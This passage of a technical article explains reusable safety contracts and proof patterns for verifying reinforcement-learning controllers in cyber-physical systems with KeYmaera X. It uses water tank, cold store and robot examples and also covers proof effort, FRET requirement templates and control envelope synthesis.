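For the tank, this simplifies to i_rl − sup ≥ rr, and the program adds this condition to the contracts for degraded service and no service. No action can satisfy the condition unless the pump is strong enough. With rr = 0.5 metres per hour, the agent must request at least 0.5 while the supply is closed and at least 1.0 during degraded service. The level then rises from 2.2 metres to 2.7 after one hour, which permits degraded service, and to 4.2 after four hours, which permits full service. An agent that runs the pump at its maximum from the start needs only one hour to reach a level that permits full service.

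A safety proof cannot directly establish that "consumers eventually get full service again", because that is a liveness property. With a fixed rate, the recovery time has an upper bound, so the claim can become "full service within five hours of the repair", which a finite run can refute. The table includes such a claim for the repaired pump. The two recovery properties were the hardest of the ten to prove.

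The recovery condition has no solution for the robot because, under low stress, every action loses distance in the worst case. Even if the robot stands still, an opponent can come closer by V·T_S. An opponent parked beside it can therefore block it forever, even without any disturbance. In the tank, by contrast, the agent controls the outflow, so a working pump can raise the level again. Recovery might be provable for two robots if a contract required both to keep moving apart.

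### Stress without probabilities

Adelt and colleagues model all the stressors as nondeterministic, like the pump failures in the 2023 safety proof, because probability distributions are often unavailable or hard to obtain. This can also cover pumps that break down together in a storm, which would be nearly impossible in a model with independent random failures. The guarantee has no time limit. According to the University of Münster, quantitative methods for such systems work only for certain classes of models and for properties over a limited time.

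As with the earlier contracts, the drawback is that the result contains no probabilities. Calculating them requires a different model, such as stochastic hybrid automata. Blohm, Schulz and colleagues (2025) translate Simulink diagrams into these automata in *Modeling Uncertainty*.

Bounds are hard to choose correctly. Suppose the robot's sensor error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, and so has no upper bound. A limit of 0.2 metres is four standard deviations, which the error exceeds about once in 32,000 readings. With two readings per second and independent errors, this happens every four or five hours. Not every such reading leads to an accident, but the theorem covers none of them. A limit of 0.3 metres would be exceeded only about once in 16 years of continuous operation, but it would reduce the permitted speed at 2.0 metres from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s. The engineer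 who picks η_high therefore still has to judge probabilities, but does so before the proof.

The conditional form of the tank's properties offers a modest way to connect the two. Suppose maintenance records show that 2 per cent of outages last two hours or longer. If the records are typical of outages that begin during full service, at least 98 per cent of those outages leave consumers with degraded service or better until the pump works again. The proof guarantees this level of service during any such outage shorter than two hours, for every agent that keeps the contract, and the records show how many outages are that short.

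## How much verification work the reusable contracts save

A safety proof for a new plant can take days of expert work, and few engineers will repeat all that work for every system they build. The Münster group tries to reduce it through reuse. *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Domain-Specific Abstractions* (Herber, Adelt and Tasche, 2025) describes two forms of reuse. An automatic translation reuses the formal meaning of each building block in every model that contains it, and templates reuse the structure of contracts and invariants. The researchers call both domain-specific abstractions because both use what systems of one kind have in common. The group also applies the translation idea outside Simulink, to SystemC, a C++ library for modelling hardware together with its software.

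The work on one system consists of six tasks:

| Task | What reduces it | What someone still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Building the formal model | Automatic translation from Simulink | Replace unsupported blocks, add disturbances, compare the result with the diagram |
| Stating the property | A pattern gives the form of the formula | Choose the critical variable and its limit |
| Writing the contract | A pattern gives the structure | Find the worst-case reaction and show that a permitted action always exists |
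| Finding the loop invariant | A rule derives it from the contract | Add whatever the particular system needs beyond the rule |
| Carrying out the proof | KeYmaera X automates routine steps | Guide the prover through the rest |
| Redoing the proof after a change | Symbols instead of numbers, and contracts in place of components | Repeat every part that depends on the change |

### What the patterns leave to the engineer

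The cold store and the water tank have nearly the same proof, which suggests how much reuse could save. Let v be a quantity that has to stay at or above a limit θ. Suppose that while the action a is in force, v changes at a rate of at least ρ(a), which is negative if v can fall. For the tank, ρ(a) is i − sup. The contract and the invariant are then

```
C:   v + ρ(a)·T_S ≥ θ
J:   v ≥ θ  ∧  v + ρ(a)·(T_S − c) ≥ θ
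```

While the physics runs, the forecast in J changes at the rate v' − ρ(a), which is never negative, and the rest of the proof is the same as for the tank. This argument also works for the cold store, with the signs reversed because its limit is an upper one. Only the proof that the bound on the rate is correct differs between the two systems. It needs d ≤ sup for the tank and w ≤ W for the cold store.

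In principle, someone could prove this once as a general theorem, and engineers would then only have to check the bound for each new system. The Münster patterns are instead templates for formulas, so the user still has to run a proof in KeYmaera X for every system.

The engineer also has to notice when a system does not fit the scheme. The drone and the robot with real brakes both needed a reserve for stopping, and finding that reserve required an understanding of the physics. The template leaves the worst-case reaction for the engineer to fill in, so it is little help without that understanding.

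To model failures and noise, the engineer also has to add the stressors, the observers and the choice between service levels by hand. The 2024 resilience study left fully integrating these patterns into the automatic translation for future work. The University of Münster's tool page lists the study's models and proofs but no such integration, so it may not be finished. The group also wants to write guidelines for choosing service levels and thresholds, and to generate such specifications automatically with methods from symbolic AI.

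### The measured effort

The most detailed figures come from the ten resilience proofs of 2024. The two hardest were about the water tank after a pump repair:

| What the proof establishes | Manual proof steps | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers get at least degraded service once the pump has worked for a certain time | 169 | About two person-days |
| Consumers get full service once the pump has worked for a longer time | 259 | About three person-days |
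| Each of the other eight properties | Varies | Less than one person-day |

All ten proofs together therefore took less than about 13 person-days.

The two recovery proofs were probably harder because the threshold pattern doesn't supply everything they need. A threshold invariant only has to show that the water level stays above a limit. A recovery proof has to connect the level with the time since the repair, for example with a condition such as

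```
h ≥ h_min + rr·(t − t_repair)
```

which would have to hold until the tank is full enough for a higher service level. Here rr is the guaranteed recovery rate and t_repair the time at which the observer recorded the repair. The invariant also has to remain true if the pump fails again, and at moments between two decisions.

Both of these proofs work out at about 85 steps per person-day. This figure is not reliable as a conversion rate because it comes from two rounded estimates for two similar theorems. The researchers call the number of steps only a rough comparison of effort. More steps usually mean more work, but a proof can also be short because its author applied the rules well or found a clever invariant, which may have taken a long time.

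The number of steps also depends on how much the user leaves to the prover. Mitsch (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*, gives the example of a car that accelerates or brakes and must never roll backwards. The model file already contains the invariant v ≥ 0. One proof is the single command `auto`, and another proof of the same theorem is a script that lists the individual steps.

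The example also suggests where a pattern can save time during the proof. A user who gets the invariant from a template can write it into the model and let the prover try the rest. Without an invariant, the user may spend hours on a proof attempt that cannot succeed, and the number of steps in the final proof does not include that work.

The working times cover only the proofs and exclude the time spent developing the service levels, contracts and observers. The people who did the proofs had also designed the patterns and knew KeYmaera X well, so an engineer new to dL would need longer, perhaps much longer.

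### Why the size of the saving is unknown

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how long the same proofs take with and without the patterns, which would be needed to say how much time they save. The claim that patterns reduce effort rests on the reasoning that an engineer who can fill in a template doesn't have to invent the formula. In its description of the Safe ILIAS project, the University of Münster promises a significant reduction in manual effort, but as a goal of the research, not as a result.

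The argument is plausible, at least for systems that resemble the existing case studies. The same threshold pattern covers both a water level and the distance between two machines, which seem quite different. But the group derived its patterns from recurring problems in systems like these, so a good fit is unsurprising. A better test would be for engineers outside the group to apply the patterns to a system that wasn't used to design them.

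In such a test, researchers could give several teams the same Simulink model and informal requirements, but give the patterns to only some of them. They should count the hours spent on failed attempts and check whether the finished contracts leave the agent enough freedom, because a team could finish early with a contract that permits almost nothing. The same person should not verify a system first without the patterns and then with them, since the second proof would be easier anyway.

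A benchmark for component-based proofs uses three case studies, including a robot that avoids collisions. Researchers had already modelled and verified each system as a whole, and the systems are easy to split into components, so the benchmark can compare component-based and whole-system proofs of the same system. A benchmark for contract patterns could likewise start from systems that already have proofs without patterns.

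A fair estimate of the work saved would also subtract the time it takes to develop a pattern. If only two systems use the pattern, writing their contracts by hand might have been quicker.

### What has to be redone after a change

The clearest saving comes from retraining. A team may train an agent twenty times while adjusting the reward or network size. As long as the contract and the rest of the system stay the same, the team can use one system proof and the same runtime monitor for all twenty versions.

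Changing a number takes almost as little work if the proof treats it as a symbol. Suppose the operator of the cold store replaces the cooling unit with one that cools by at most 0.3 degrees per minute instead of 0.5. The theorem still applies because it requires this rate to be at least W, the maximum heat inflow, which is 0.2. If the operator also moves the store to a hotter building where W is 0.35, the condition fails. No new proof can fix that, because at 8 degrees the unit would be too weak to keep the vaccines cold.

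If an ordinary component changes, the engineer has to prove that the new version satisfies the old contract. The system proof then stays valid because it relies only on the contract. The Münster approach also includes feature models, which describe the variants of a component. If every variant satisfies the same contract, one system proof covers them all.

This stops working when the new component cannot satisfy the old contract. For example, a cheaper level sensor might be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, although the old contract guaranteed an exact reading. The agent's contract then needs a larger margin, and the engineer has to prove the system safe again. The new proof will probably resemble the old one, but KeYmaera X has to check it from the beginning.

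Other researchers have automated part of this work. They proved that a system is safe if its components are safe and their contracts are compatible, and they used this result to build a KeYmaera X tactic that generates the system's proof from the proofs of its components. The contracts in this method limit how large the values exchanged between components can be and how fast those values can change.

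Changes to the structure of the model require the most work. A new kind of disturbance allows behaviour that the old proof does not cover, so the engineer needs a new contract, invariant and proof. Even an unchanged system can require work if the prover changes, as the researchers in the Autoware study found when a newer version of KeYmaera X no longer included the tactics they had used.

### Writing contracts in restricted English

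Engineers who know the plant best may be unable to read a dL formula. For them, Adelt and colleagues extended the requirements tool FRET in 2025 with templates for contracts. FRET is open source, and its users write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) gives the format as a fixed sequence of fields:

```
scope condition component* shall* probability timing response*
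```

The asterisks mark the compulsory fields. The scope names the modes of operation in which the requirement applies, and the condition states what has to be true for it to take effect. A requirement for the water tank could be

```
the tank shall always satisfy h >= h_min
```

with "the tank" as the component, "always" as the timing and the rest as the response. FRET normally translates such a sentence into linear temporal logic, or into a probabilistic logic if the author fills in the probability field. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), FRET can also generate contracts for a model checker and runtime monitors, but it has no automatic translation for proof-based methods such as Event-B. The new templates provide a route to dL, so that a user can prove a requirement in KeYmaera X and enforce the resulting contract at run time.

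"Always" is hard to translate for a physical system. In linear temporal logic, it refers to every step in a sequence. For the tank, it has to include every instant between two decisions, so the agent's contract must contain a forecast. A template can provide the form of the forecast, but the engineer has to know that the worst case is a demand equal to the supply limit, because the English sentence doesn't include that information.

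Adelt and colleagues applied the templates to several case studies and showed that the templates yield the necessary properties and contracts. This is evidence that the format can express what the proofs need. The case studies don't show whether engineers make fewer mistakes with the format, which would require watching engineers use it.

FRET could also help with contracts by simulating requirements and checking whether a set of them is realisable, meaning that some component could satisfy all of them. This check resembles asking whether the agent always has a permitted action. Users can arrange requirements as parents and children, for example with a safety requirement for the whole tank above the contracts of its components. But this arrangement only organises the list and has no logical meaning, so the proof that the contracts together make the tank safe still has to come from KeYmaera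 X.

### Calculating the safe actions

A program can also calculate the contract from a model of the system. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) treats control as a game between two players. Angel chooses for the controller and tries to maintain the desired property, while Demon chooses for the environment and tries to prevent this. The result is a control envelope, which describes a set of safe actions for each state instead of a single best action. A learning agent could choose freely within the envelope, as it does within a contract.

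The program assigns each decision point in the game a formula describing states from which Angel can still win. Kabra and colleagues call this assignment a subvalue map. An action is permitted if it leads to a state that satisfies the formula for the next decision point.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for the water tank, if the controller decides at the start of every pass through the loop:

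1. Guess that the controller can keep the tank safe from every state with h ≥ h_min.
2. Work backwards through the physics. After choosing i and sup, the controller wins if h + (i − d)·t ≥ h_min for every demand d from 0 to sup and every time t from 0 to T_S.
3. Eliminate d and t. The condition becomes h ≥ h_min ∧ h + (i − sup)·T_S ≥ h_min.
4. Check the guess from the first step. Whenever h ≥ h_min, the choice i = 0 and sup = 0 satisfies the condition, so the guess was right.

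The third step produces the contract, including the worst-case reaction, which the engineer previously had to write. The fourth step proves that a permitted action always exists, which previously took a separate proof. Kabra and colleagues require that such an action always exists by demanding what they call an inductive subvalue map.

The first step is the difficult one. For the drone, a height of at least 10 metres is not enough, because a drone at 10 metres may be descending too fast to stop. The program would have to find how much extra height the drone needs for braking. The algorithm of Kabra and colleagues therefore relies on a procedure that proposes invariants. One technique in this procedure is to replace a loop with a simpler game. For example, if Angel may add a to the speed v any number of times, the program first analyses a single addition of n·a with any n ≥ 0. Because n need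 not be a whole number, the program then checks whether the resulting formula works for the original loop.

If a game has no loops and its differential equations have polynomial solutions, the program can do the backward calculation automatically. The tank meets the second condition because its level changes at a constant rate. The cold store that warms more slowly as it approaches the hall's temperature does not, because its solution contains an exponential function. For such systems, the method must analyze the differential equation without using an exact solution, much as a person does with a differential invariant.

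Kabra and colleagues prove that every game has a best subvalue map, which permits as many actions as any winning strategy can allow. Their practical algorithm searches for maps that make it fast to check whether an action is permitted, since a monitor may have to respond within milliseconds. The map it finds may therefore permit fewer actions than the best one. They tested the implementation on examples from several areas of control, benchmarks from the literature and automatically generated problems.

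The method handles liveness as well as safety. For the tank, one could ask for an envelope in which full service to consumers is guaranteed to resume after a repair. The Münster contracts need a recovery rate and a time limit for this.

This program could not take a translated Simulink model directly as input. The dL model of the tank uses the same notation for the agent's choice of inflow (`i := *`) and the consumers' choice of demand (`d := *`), but a game has to specify which player makes each choice. Someone would have to add this information by hand or extend the translator, which should be feasible because the Simulink diagram already shows which signals come from the RL Agent block.
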